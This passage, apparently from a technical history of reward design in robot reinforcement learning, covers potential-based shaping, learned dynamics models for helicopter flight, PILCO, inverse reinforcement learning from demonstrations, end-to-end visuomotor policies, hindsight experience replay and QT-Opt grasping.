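The ideal potential for each state would be its best achievable value. For Klassen's bicycle, without discounting, these values are 97, 98, 99 and 100. If they are used as the potential, a step towards the goal earns −1 + 98 − 97 = 0, and a step back earns −1 + 97 − 98 = −2. The learner can then recognise the right action from the immediate reward alone. But the learner is trying to find those values, and a designer who already had them would have little need for reinforcement learning.

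Ng and colleagues therefore used rough estimates. In one test, an agent had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one and received a reward of -1 for each step. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. The agent would advance about 0.8 squares per step on average, so they set the potential to minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential, to test a guess on the wrong scale. The agent learned faster with either potential than without shaping.

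In a harder version the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential there was

−*t* × (5 − *n* − 0.5) / 5,

where *n* is the number of flags collected so far and *t* is an estimate of the steps the whole task needs. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of *t*. This resembles the rewards that Matarić's robots received for grasping a puck or dropping it at home, except that an agent cannot profit from repeating a subgoal.

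Bahrpeyma's review also covers Laud and DeJong's 2003 explanation of why shaping helps. They defined the reward horizon as the number of decisions between an action and the first informative reward, and showed that when it is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of states rather than the size of the whole problem. Shaping helps if it shortens the horizon, and a potential does this only if it rises along routes that lead to the goal. A potential based on the straight-line distance from the hand to a cup doesn't rise along the route to the cup if a box is in the way. Writing the distance as a potential means that pressing against the box forever is no longer the best strategy, but the shaping still steers the arm to the box first.

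### Training that stops too soon

The theorem describes optimal policies, but a robot that trains for a limited time may never reach one. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) demonstrated this with an agent that had to cross a 25-by-25 grid. They used the ideal potential, which is the best achievable value from each state. The agent learned quickly when its value estimates started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps.

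This is because under this potential the right action earns 0 and every other action earns less. An agent whose estimates start at 1 rates every untried action above the right one, so it has to try them all, often several times. If the estimates start at −1, the agent can settle on a slightly wrong action that it happens to try first, because that action looks better than the untried right one.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the end states. The constant does not change the best policy in theory, but it raises or lowers each shaping reward, and in practice it determined whether their agents learned at all. In a second grid experiment, the agent earned a reward only at the goal, and the potential came from the exact distance to the goal. The agent learned the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched its starting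 estimates.

They found a similar effect with neural networks on Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car loses 1 per step, and the potential was its speed. Agents solved the task reliably with only two of the constants tested, and did best with the one that offset the step penalty. The designer still has to tune a number, but a poor choice now lengthens training without changing the task.

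Discounting causes a further problem when progress per step is small, as it is for robots that issue a hundred commands a second. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a robot improves its potential from 10 to 10.1. Its shaping reward is 0.99 × 10.1 − 10 = −0.001, a slight penalty for making progress. The long-run totals are still correct, but a learner early in training can rely only on the individual rewards.

### Where episodes end

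After the sum cancels, a term for the last state remains, which matters because most robot training uses episodes that end. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, from 2024, shows that shaping changes the return of an episode of *H* steps by γᴴΦ(*s*ᴴ) − Φ(*s*₀), and the policy has some control over *s*ᴴ. If time runs out when the bicycle is one step from the goal, the policy keeps a bonus of 9 even though it did not complete the task.

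*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) remedies this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, so that the last step cancels whatever guidance reward the robot has accumulated. Müller and Kudenko stress that this has to include episodes that stop at a time limit.

This has a drawback when the only original reward is for reaching the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that all episodes that miss the goal then have the same total reward, however close they came. A method that learns from individual steps can still use the shaping, but one that compares whole episodes cannot. The paper keeps the non-zero potentials and gives up the guarantee.

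Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can also slow learning. When Müller and Kudenko gave their grid agent a reward of −1 per step, the matching constant made the potentials strongly negative, so ending an episode anywhere raised the potential to zero and gave the agent a large reward. Some agents found the goal quickly, but others went back and forth around a square where an earlier episode had timed out, and did not learn the task within the training budget. With unlimited training, they would have recovered.

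### When the original reward is wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies of the original reward, so it also preserves the effects of any mistakes in that reward. If the bicycle loses 1 per step and earns nothing for reaching the goal, and falling over ends the episode, then its best policy is to fall at once, with or without shaping. Müller and Kudenko argue more generally that the incentive to finish at the goal rather than elsewhere has to come from the original reward.

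Ng and colleagues solved one part of the problem that Randløv and Alstrøm ran into. A designer can add guidance without changing the task, provided that the original reward already specifies the task correctly. Such a reward is easy to write for the bicycle, but for a robot that should walk well, the original reward is itself a list of hand-weighted terms.

### A test on a running humanoid

Most early tests used grids or other small problems. In 2023, Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tried the method on a simulated version of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot. They held its arms still, and the policy set target angles for the ten leg joints 100 times a second. The robot had to run at commanded speeds and turning rates while the simulator gave it random pushes and varied the ground's friction. Each training run simulated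 4,096 copies of the robot at once and converged in about half an hour on one graphics card.

The original reward had eight terms. Two rewarded matching the commanded speed and turning rate. The others penalized jerky commands, high torques, joints near their limits and failures such as tipping over. Jeon and colleagues tuned the terms' weights until the robot ran reasonably well and then kept them fixed.

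They then tested three common guidance terms, for keeping the body upright, keeping it at a height of 0.6 metres, and keeping the legs straight and symmetrical. In one condition, each term rewarded the robot at every step according to how well it met the target. In another, each term rewarded only the change in that measure. They trained ten policies in each condition and compared them using only the original eight terms.

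| Rewards | Score on the original terms | Variance across ten runs | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms only | Between the other two | 2.025 | Legs turned inwards; many failures in fast turns |
| With direct guidance | Slightly lower | 1.905 | Normal gait; average height 0.596 m |
| With guidance as potentials | Slightly higher | 0.946 | Normal gait; average height 0.639 m |

The potentials sped up learning only marginally, whereas earlier reports on small problems had found larger gains. Their main advantage was that performance depended less on the weights. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one guidance term at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times it. When guidance terms were added directly to the reward with large weights, the robot met their targets but did worse on the original terms. The reward for staying upright did the most harm, because a running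 body sways and leans into turns. Policies trained with potentials performed much more consistently across the range.

This is what the theorem would lead one to expect, although Jeon and colleagues had departed from it. Training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping term, so they rewarded the plain change Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) while the learner continued to discount at 0.99. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee. The departure is small, however, because

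Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) = [0.99Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)] + 0.01Φ(*s*′).

The bracket is a proper shaping term. What remains is the direct reward at one hundredth of the weight.

The inward-turned legs show that guidance can affect what a robot learns even when it barely changes the objective. Jeon and colleagues think this stance helped the robot avoid falling early in training and then persisted. The policies trained with potentials had straighter legs and scored slightly higher on the same original terms, so the inward stance was probably left over from early training rather than the best solution to the original reward.

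Whether the potentials worked better than direct guidance depends on what the designers wanted. If the height of 0.6 metres was only a hint, running 4 centimetres higher was fine. If it was a requirement, direct guidance did better, and height should have been one of the original reward terms. The policy with direct guidance also followed the commanded speed most closely, though the difference was not significant on average. It scored lower on the weighted total, but Jeon and colleagues had chosen those weights by hand.

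The recommendation to convert direct terms into potentials where possible is based on evidence from one simulated robot and one task. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), a review, reports that engineers still mostly weight direct terms by hand and lists potentials as one way to make the tuning easier.

A later comparison of training with and without changes in potential had mixed results. *MAPL* (2026) describes a method that learns rewards for walking robots from preferences on several criteria and adds changes in potential to those rewards. On four locomotion tasks, removing these terms slowed training and made the final policies worse. Adding them to two competing methods, one of which used rewards from a language model, often made training unstable or made it level off early. The paper attributes this to badly structured rewards in the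 competing methods. But a correctly formed potential leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the original reward, so the problem more likely lay in the training process or the details of the added term.

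## 2000 to 2013: learned dynamics and rewards inferred from experts

Shaping can reduce the number of trials a robot needs, but even a few bad trials could destroy a helicopter. *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Kim and colleagues, 2003) used a Yamaha R-50 that was 3.6 metres long and cost about $70,000. Its dynamics were also hard to write down. For example, the tail rotor that stops a helicopter's body from spinning also pushes it sideways, so the helicopter has to lean slightly to hover in one place. The researchers therefore recorded a human pilot, fitted a transition model to the recording, and trained the policy in that model, but they still wrote the cost function by hand.

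### A transition model from eight minutes of flight

The state consisted of 12 numbers for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation, and the pilot had four controls. Ng and colleagues fitted the model to 339 seconds of flight and tested it on another 140. To predict how the state would change over the next fiftieth of a second, their program fitted a linear formula to the recorded moments, giving most weight to those that resembled the present one. The coefficients were

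β = (*X*ᵀ*WX*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Wy*,

where the rows of *X* hold the recorded states and commands, *y* holds the changes that followed, and *W* holds the weights. The scatter around the formula gave an estimate of the noise.

People supplied part of this model too. A helicopter behaves the same way whether it faces north or east, so the team described its motion relative to its own body. They set some coefficients by hand, such as a zero for the direct effect of roll angle on forward velocity, and added three variables for delays in the controls. An earlier controller had flown this helicopter in simulation but not in reality, so they also checked that the recorded flights rarely strayed outside the model's error bars over longer periods.

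The policy was a small neural network whose connections the team chose by reasoning about which control should respond to which part of the state. To score a set of network weights, they simulated 30 flights of 35 seconds each. They drew the random numbers for the noise once and reused them for every policy, so differences in score came from the policies rather than from different noise. The learned policy kept the helicopter stable on its first real flight, and it hovered more steadily than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha. *Inverted Autonomous Helicopter Flight Via Reinforcement Learning* (2004) describes using the same approach, with a model learned from flight data, to produce a controller for sustained upside-down flight.

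Bagnell and Schneider had already flown a helicopter with a learned controller in *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods* (2001), though it handled only the controls that tilt the rotor. They scored each controller by its average performance over many models consistent with the data, because they objected to the usual practice of treating the most likely model as the truth. This averaging favours controllers that still work if the most likely model is wrong.

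### Hovering and following a path

For hovering, Ng and colleagues wrote a quadratic cost much like the linear quadratic regulator's. It penalized the squares of position and heading errors, velocities and control inputs. They weighted the terms to be roughly equal in size, which is close to Bryson's rule.

This cost function was unsuitable for competition manoeuvres. A simple way to make a hovering helicopter follow a path is to move its target point along the path. But the helicopter always trails a moving target, so a helicopter flying exactly along the path, two metres behind its target, would be penalized for a two-metre error at every step. It might then fly more aggressively to close a gap that did not matter, and become less accurate in other directions. The team changed the cost function to penalize distance from the path itself.

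A helicopter hovering anywhere on the path would then have no position error, so they also rewarded progress with a potential that rose along the path. In theory, rewarding changes in potential cannot make progress worthwhile if the original reward does not depend on it, but here a simulated flight that ended further along the path could keep a higher total reward. The policy also still followed a moving target, so it was unlikely to hover in place. With these changes, the helicopter flew fairly accurately through three manoeuvres from the hardest class of a model-helicopter competition.

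### Why a policy exploits errors in its model

A program that searches for a policy in a learned model picks the one with the highest predicted return. That prediction is the true return plus an error, so the search favours policies whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose ten policies are equally good in reality and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predicted return of the policy that looks best will, on average, be about 1.5 too high. With a thousand such policies, it will be about 3.2 too high. A more thorough search therefore increases the overestimate, unless new data from the robot correct the model.

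The danger is greatest where there are few data. In the helicopter's model, the matrix *X*ᵀ*WX* has no usable inverse if too few recorded moments resemble the current one. Ng and colleagues treated this as a crash, ending the simulated flight with a reward of −50,000. This part of the reward function discouraged the policy from flying where the model had too little data to be reliable.

How much model errors matter depends on the task. Kober and colleagues observe that policies trained in a model often work on the real robot if the task is self-stabilizing, but often fail if small errors grow, as they do when balancing a pole. Sometimes a task looks harder in simulation than it is. In one of their own tasks, a robot arm had to keep bouncing a ball on a racket, with an elastic string joining the two. In simulation, the bounces seemed very hard to control, but the task was easier on the real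 robot because the string pulled the ball back.

### PILCO and the value of admitting ignorance

*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) accounted for the model's uncertainty when searching for a policy. Its model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a range of outcomes rather than one. The range is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. An ordinary fitted function also makes predictions far from the data, but they are essentially arbitrary, and the learner has no indication that they are unreliable.

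PILCO begins with a few random commands and fits the model to the resulting data. It then predicts a whole trial as a sequence of probability distributions over states, calculates the expected cost, and adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce it. Once the policy stops improving in the model, the robot runs one real trial, and PILCO adds the new data and repeats the cycle.

PILCO's main physical test was to swing up and balance a pendulum that hung freely from a cart on a track. It learned the dynamics and a policy with 305 parameters from 17.5 seconds of experience. Earlier methods that started from scratch had needed at least ten times as much. With a simulated unicycle, PILCO needed about 20 trials, or 30 seconds of experience, to learn a policy that kept the unicycle upright in about 93% of 1,000 tests.

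Deisenroth and Rasmussen say that PILCO needs no expert knowledge such as demonstrations or equations of motion. They did, however, write the cost,

*c*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−‖*x* − *x*\*‖² / σ²),

where *x*\* is the target state and σ sets the width of the region that counts as close. The cost is 0 at the target and levels off at 1 far away. This shape affects how the learner treats uncertainty. Take a single state variable, and measure distances in units of σ. The table gives the expected cost of a state that the model predicts exactly, and of one that it predicts with a standard deviation of 2.

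| Predicted distance from the target | PILCO's cost, exact prediction | PILCO's cost, uncertain prediction | Quadratic cost, exact prediction | Quadratic cost, uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.88 | 9 | 13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 4 |

Uncertainty lowers PILCO's expected cost far from the target, because an uncertain outcome might be close to it. This encourages the learner to try unfamiliar actions early on and predictable ones near the target, whereas a quadratic cost penalizes uncertainty at any distance.

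Deisenroth and Rasmussen report that PILCO could still learn the cart task without the hidden shaping of a wide cost, which guides the learner from further away. They reduced the width σ to a millionth of a metre, which makes the reward almost sparse. They warn that this isn't guaranteed to work, because the learner gets no guidance if none of its predictions overlap the target. Removing the model's uncertainty and keeping only its average prediction did more damage. Learning then failed on a simulated version of the cart task, because the early data contained no states near the target and the model's confident predictions there were useless. From 2018 onwards, other researchers trained neural networks as "world models" for tasks with much richer observations.

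### Inferring the reward from an expert

A quadratic cost with a few weights was enough for hovering or balancing a pole. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) considered highway driving, where people trade off speed, following distance, lane preference, how often they change lanes, and the safety of pedestrians. Although both could drive, neither thought they could write down the weights for driving well. They saw the difficulty of writing rewards by hand as a significant barrier to the wider use of reinforcement learning.

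Their alternative was to demonstrate the task and infer a reward from the demonstration, which is inverse reinforcement learning. They assumed that the expert's reward has the form

*R*(*s*) = *w* · φ(*s*) = *w*₁φ₁(*s*) + *w*₂φ₂(*s*) + …,

where each feature φ measures something about the state, such as whether the car is in the right lane. People choose the features, and the weights *w* are unknown. The expected return of a policy π is then *w* · μ(π), where

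μ(π) = E[φ(*s*₀) + γφ(*s*₁) + γ²φ(*s*₂) + …]

contains the discounted total of each feature. Abbeel and Ng call these totals feature expectations. For the arm reaching for a cup 40 cm away, with γ = 0.9 and effort counted as a feature of the action, they are as follows.

| Feature | Fast reach | Slow reach | Staying still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the cup | 2.00 | 5.61 | 13.76 |
| Effort | 7.60 | 3.44 | 0 |
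| Hand at the cup | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0 |

With weights of −1, −0.1 and 10, the fast reach has a return of −2 − 0.76 + 9 = 6.24, as before. Another policy with the same three totals would have the same return under any weights. A learner can therefore match the expert's performance without knowing the expert's weights. If the weight vector has length at most 1, two policies' returns differ by at most the distance between their sets of totals.

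The algorithm uses this fact in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, calculate its feature expectations, and return to step 2.

In a simpler version, the new weights are the differences between the expert's totals and those of the closest mixture of earlier policies. If the learner collides more often than the expert, collisions receive a negative weight in the next round. Afterward, the designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or the program can choose among them at random, in proportions that make their average totals match the expert's.

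In theory, the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 16,384 squares divided into 64 regions, with one feature for each region. Their method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions. It needed fewer because the hand-written features left it only 64 numbers to infer.

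They then drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad. The features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. For each style, they ran 30 rounds of the algorithm and selected a policy by inspection, and every selected policy imitated its style.

| Style | Collisions in the demonstration | Collisions by the learned policy | Weight on collisions |
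|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars and prefer the right lane | 0 | 0.0001 | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
| Keep right, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0 | 0 | −0.106 |
| Drive beside the road, returning to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 |

The last two styles had the same collision rate, but only one driver was trying to collide. The inferred weight on collisions was about eleven times as large for that driver, since a strong preference for the middle lane could explain the other driver's crashes. The weights mostly make sense, but Abbeel and Ng stress that their theoretical guarantee covers only the policy's performance, not the weights.

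### Many rewards fit the same demonstration

Suppose an expert demonstrates the slow reach for the cup. With the same distance weight and bonus as before, this is the best of the three options for any effort penalty between about 1.28 and 4.49, so the demonstration is consistent with every value in that range. But these values can lead to different behavior when conditions change. If the arm picks up a load that doubles the effort of every movement, it still reaches slowly for the cup with a penalty of 2 but stays where it is with a penalty of 4.

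Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterized the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good, and every reward that differs from the true one by a change in potential. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a later approach for noisy and imperfect demonstrations. The approach replaces the single best policy with a probability distribution over decisions, chosen to assume as little as possible beyond what the demonstrations show.

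None of this helps when the designer leaves out a feature. If the car's features do not include pedestrians, no choice of weights can express the driver's care to avoid them. Abbeel and Ng show that the harm is limited if the features capture the true reward almost exactly, but the designer has to judge whether they do. Later researchers applied similar inference to hand-written rewards, treating the formula as imperfect evidence of what the designer wanted.

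### Twenty-four weights for an aerobatic helicopter

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, used these ideas to fly flips, rolls and two kinds of funnel, in which the steeply tilted helicopter flies in a circle with its nose or tail pointing at the centre. They wanted to avoid exploration, because trying unfamiliar manoeuvres would crash the helicopter. They first fitted a model to data from a pilot's flights. If a controller then failed in a test flight, they added that flight to the data and refitted the model. Five minutes of ordinary upright flight gave a good enough model for flips and rolls, but the funnels needed two more rounds of testing and refitting.

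The first controllers flew poorly because they switched rapidly between high and low commands, so the team added a penalty on changes in the commands. One reason for such penalties, according to Kober and colleagues, is that simple models represent the effects of rapidly changing commands very badly. But a flip requires some fast changes. The team therefore first calculated an ideal sequence of commands, then penalized only changes that departed from it.

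The final reward had 24 features: the squared errors in the state, the squared commands, the squared changes in commands, and the squares of errors accumulated over time. To set their weights, Abbeel and colleagues recorded a pilot flying and ran the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. Its guarantee applies to the final policies, and the intermediate weights often gave policies that were unsafe to fly. So they applied the same principle by hand, comparing the helicopter's flight with the pilot's and changing the weights of the features that differed most.

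For the flip, they spent about an hour choosing weights by hand, until the controller could flip indefinitely in the simulator. The real helicopter oscillated, which it had not done in the pilot's flips, so they increased the penalty on changes in the commands, which gave the final controller. They could see from the demonstration which weight to change, and finding it by trial and error alone might have taken much longer. In the tail-in funnel, the helicopter stayed within an average of about 1.5 metres of its intended path for twelve circuits, whereas expert pilots can keep that up for one or two.

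Hand-drawn target paths were also part of the difficulty, because a hand-drawn flip may be impossible for a helicopter to fly. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, inferred the path from demonstrations instead. For each manoeuvre they recorded about ten attempts and kept about five good ones. Their algorithm treated each attempt as a distorted copy of one intended flight and estimated both that flight and the timing of each copy. A simple average would not have worked, because the attempts ran at different speeds and the average of several possible flights may be impossible to fly. They also used the aligned attempts to correct the transition model, which had sometimes been wrong by three times the acceleration due to gravity.

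They still wrote a reward that penalized departures from the path, but a fairly wide range of rewards now worked well, probably because the helicopter could almost fly the path exactly. After an initial 20 minutes of flight data, which served for every manoeuvre, teaching a new one took less than an hour. These results are stronger evidence for learning from demonstrations than the 2006 flights, where people still set the weights. The method depended on an expert who could already perform the manoeuvre, or something close to it.

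### Ball-in-a-cup and the "curse of goal specification"

In ball-in-a-cup, a ball hangs on a string from a cup, and the player has to swing it up and catch it. Kober and colleagues use the game to show that even a task with an obvious measure of success may need a less obvious reward. The natural reward is sparse, with 1 if the ball is in the cup and 0 if it isn't.

To make the task learnable, the designers replaced this reward with one based on the distance and direction between the ball and the cup. With distance alone, a ball five centimetres above the rim would score the same as one five centimetres below it, though only the first can drop in. The new reward gives the robot credit for near misses, but the designers had to work out what counts as one.

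The survey lists the "curse of goal specification" among the main challenges of robot learning, alongside the difficulty of running real trials, errors in models and the huge number of possible states. Sparse rewards are one part of this problem. Another is that success may conflict with something the designer left out of the reward. For example, a table tennis robot that hits the ball very hard might win points but damage its arm.

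For the robot that bounced a ball on a racket, a designer might include in the reward the distance between the ball and the highest point it should reach. Kober and colleagues point out that many locally optimal policies would then just raise the racket with the ball resting on it. If the arm can reach high enough, this may even score better than the intended behaviour. Ignoring the string, a ball that bounces to the right height from 30 cm below it is on average 10 cm away from that height, while the distance for a ball held there on the racket is always zero.

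## 2015 to 2019: learning from camera images with hand-written rewards

A reward based on the height of a ball or the position of a cup requires a way to measure that height or position. The policy often used the same measurements. Engineers wrote a vision program that located the object and passed its coordinates to the policy. Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, replaced that program with a neural network that received camera images and output motor torques. Engineers no longer had to decide which features of an image mattered, but they still wrote the reward by hand, and it still depended on where the objects were.

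### From pixels to torques

The robot, a PR2 with two arms and a camera, learned to hang a coat hanger on a rack, put a block into a shape-sorting cube, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a toy nail and screw a cap onto a bottle. Twenty times a second, the network received a 240-by-240-pixel colour image, along with the arm's joint angles, the hand's position and their velocities. It output torques for the arm's seven joints.

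The first three layers of the network were convolutional, which means that they slide small learned filters across the image and record how strongly each patch matches. The third layer produced 32 maps of 109 × 109 values. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the value at one place in a map, the network converts it to a probability,

*p*ᵢⱼ = exp(*a*ᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(*a*),

where the sum runs over the whole map, and then calculates the average position under these probabilities. A map with one strong peak becomes the coordinates of that peak. The whole image becomes 32 points, such as a corner of the cube or a spot on the bottle cap, and the remaining layers work out the torques from these points and the joint readings. An engineer might once have chosen such points by hand. Here, 86,000 of the network's 92,000 learned parameters were for finding them.

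Levine and colleagues compared this network with two alternatives. In one, a separate network first learned to predict the target's position, and the policy used the prediction. In the other, the policy used the points the separate network had found but could not change them. The table gives success rates at target positions the robot had not practised and, for the hammer, with new grasps too.

| Task | Predicted position | Fixed points | Vision and control trained together |
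|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 58% | 88% | 100% |
| Shape-sorting cube | 0% | 83% | 92% |
| Toy hammer | 18% | 75% | 87% |
| Bottle cap | – | 58% | 83% |

The predicted positions were accurate to about a centimetre, but many of the tasks allowed errors of only a few millimetres. When vision and control were trained together, the network detected more points on the relevant objects and fewer in the background. It still performed poorly when the backdrop changed drastically or clutter hid part of the object.

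### A cost that needed more than the camera

For all four tasks, Levine and colleagues wrote a cost of the form

*c* = 0.001*d*² + log(*d*² + α) + 0.01‖*u*‖²,

where *d* is the distance between points on the hand and their target positions, *u* is the vector of torques, and α is a constant that keeps the logarithm finite at the target. The squared distance draws the hand in from far away, and the logarithm encourages precision. If α is negligible, halving the distance lowers the logarithm by about 1.4, whether the hand moves from 10 cm to 5 cm or from 2 mm to 1 mm. In the squared term, the first improvement counts 2,500 times as much as the second. For the bottle cap, they added a penalty for turning the wrist at the wrong speed, so that cost also specified how to do the job.

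Calculating *d* required the target's position. During training the robot usually held the target in its left hand, so its joint angles gave the position. For each target position, a simple controller learned the task using that position. The network then learned to produce the same commands from camera images. Levine and colleagues covered the left arm with cloth so that the network could not find the target by looking for the arm. The two stages alternated to keep the controllers and the network in agreement. The cost function and the controllers used the target's position throughout training, but the network, which became the finished policy, never received it.

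Knowing the positions made training fast, with only 156 to 288 five-second trials per task, but limited the method to objects that stayed where the robot or a person put them. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that handling freely moving objects would require more equipment, such as a motion-capture system.

Other laboratories had already installed such equipment. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists thermal cameras to track liquids, accelerometers to detect whether a door had moved, and motion capture to follow objects. Each new task could need new instruments. Engineers could instead write a vision program to calculate the reward, but end-to-end learning was supposed to make such programs unnecessary.

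### Stacking bricks in a simulator

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The simulator provided every position directly, so the policy received the positions and orientations of both bricks rather than images. It set the speeds of nine joints, three of them in the fingers. An episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

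The sparse reward was 1 for stacking the bricks. Popov and colleagues added smaller rewards for earlier stages and tried them in different combinations.

| Rewards in addition to 1 for stacking | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| 0.25 for lifting the first brick at least 3 cm | To grasp, very slowly |
| The same, and 0.125 for having the fingers close to the first brick | To grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
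| The same, and amounts that rise smoothly as the hand nears the first brick (up to 0.125) and as the held brick nears the second (from 0.25 to 0.5) | The whole task |

The rewards increase from stage to stage so that stopping early yields less than finishing the stack. An arm that held the first brick just above the second for a whole episode would collect at most 0.5 × 150 = 75, whereas policies that reliably stacked the bricks collected more than 100.

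Popov and colleagues still ran into several failures while designing these rewards. Some policies grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Others never stacked it, because they would have lost the reward for holding the brick before they earned the one for stacking. Another policy flipped the brick, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on it. The designers had reasoned that a brick 3 cm above the table must be in the robot's grip, but a point on the underside, for example, can rise that high when the brick turns over, even if the robot never picks it up.

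They mention the flip in a single clause, with a video, which shows that such a mistake can happen, but not how often. Controlled experiments on how designers get rewards wrong came later.

Popov and colleagues also trained the arm with the sparse reward alone. They started each episode at a random point along the path of a controller that could already stack the bricks, so the arm was often close to success. The arm learned the whole task in a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. This method removes the need for rewards at each stage, but it requires a demonstration or a working controller.

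### Learning from misses

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) cited the brick-stacking reward as an example of the careful weighting they wanted to avoid. Their method applies to tasks with many possible goals, such as pushing a box to any chosen spot on a table. The policy receives the goal as an extra input, and the reward is 0 if the box is within a set distance of the goal and −1 otherwise.

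Suppose the goal is spot A and the box ends up at spot B. The robot has earned −1 at every step and learned very little. The program stores the episode a second time with B as the goal and recalculates the rewards. How the box responds to the robot's actions does not depend on the goal, so the relabelled episode is still accurate, and it ends in success. The learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose, as Q-learning can.

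Andrychowicz and colleagues first illustrated this with a string of bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a particular string. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so a learner that receives −1 for every string except the goal will practically never find it. A neural network trained with Q-learning solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling, and up to 50 bits with it.

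They then trained a simulated arm to push a box, to hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and to lift a box to a point in the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling, but none of them without it. The best version relabelled steps with positions that the object reached later in the same episode. For the lifting task, they started half of the episodes with the box already in the gripper, though they later found this unnecessary if some of the goals were on the table.

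Their most surprising result came from replacing the sparse reward with a dense one,

*r* = λ|*g* − *x*|ᵖ − |*g* − *x*′|ᵖ,

where *g* is the goal, and *x* and *x*′ are the object's positions before and after the step. With λ = 0 this penalizes the remaining distance, and with λ = 1 it rewards progress. The arm did not learn any of the three tasks with any version they tried, whether or not they relabelled the goals. They suggest two reasons. Success depended on whether the object ended up within a fixed distance of the goal, which is quite different from the total that the dense reward adds up. The dense reward also penalized the clumsy pushes that a beginner makes, and some policies learned not to touch the box at all.

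Shaping can still help robots handle objects. The brick-stacking arm needed it, but its rewards were tailored to each stage of the task, whereas Andrychowicz and colleagues used simple distance formulas. Their result is also consistent with Ng and colleagues' theorem, which covers changes in potential added to the original reward. With λ = 1, the formula is a change in potential, apart from the discount factor, but Andrychowicz and colleagues used it in place of the sparse reward.

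Relabelling made a sparse reward much easier to learn from, but the program still needed the object's position, which was readily available in the simulator. To try the lifting policy on a real arm, the researchers trained a separate network to estimate the box's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in two of five attempts, and in all five after they retrained it with random errors of about a centimetre in its observations.

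### Letting the robot check its own grasp

Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, trained real arms to pick objects out of a bin, using a reward that a program calculated from two photographs. After each attempt, the arm moved out of view and the camera took a picture. The arm then tried to drop whatever it held into the bin, and the camera took another. If the pictures differed by more than a threshold, something had fallen, and the attempt earned a reward of 1. Because both pictures were taken after the attempt, the robot earned nothing for just pushing objects around.

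Because nobody had to judge the results, seven arms could collect 580,000 attempts over four months, partly at night and at weekends. The policy received a camera image, the height of the gripper and whether it was open. The arms learned through a form of Q-learning, which normally compares every available action. A gripper can move in infinitely many ways, so the program sampled 64 actions, fitted a normal distribution to the six with the highest estimated values, and sampled 64 more from that distribution.

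After another 28,000 attempts with the latest policy, the robots succeeded in 96% of 714 attempts to pick up objects they had not trained on. An earlier method, which accounted for only the next grasp, had a 78% success rate. The robots also learned to break up a block puzzle that was too wide to grip and to try again when an object slipped, although the reward had no term for either.

The program used the photographs to mark 28 attempts as failures, but three of these were actually successes, probably because the objects were too small to change the picture enough. Correcting these errors raises the success rate to 96.5%, but checking the failures could not reveal any attempts wrongly marked as successes.

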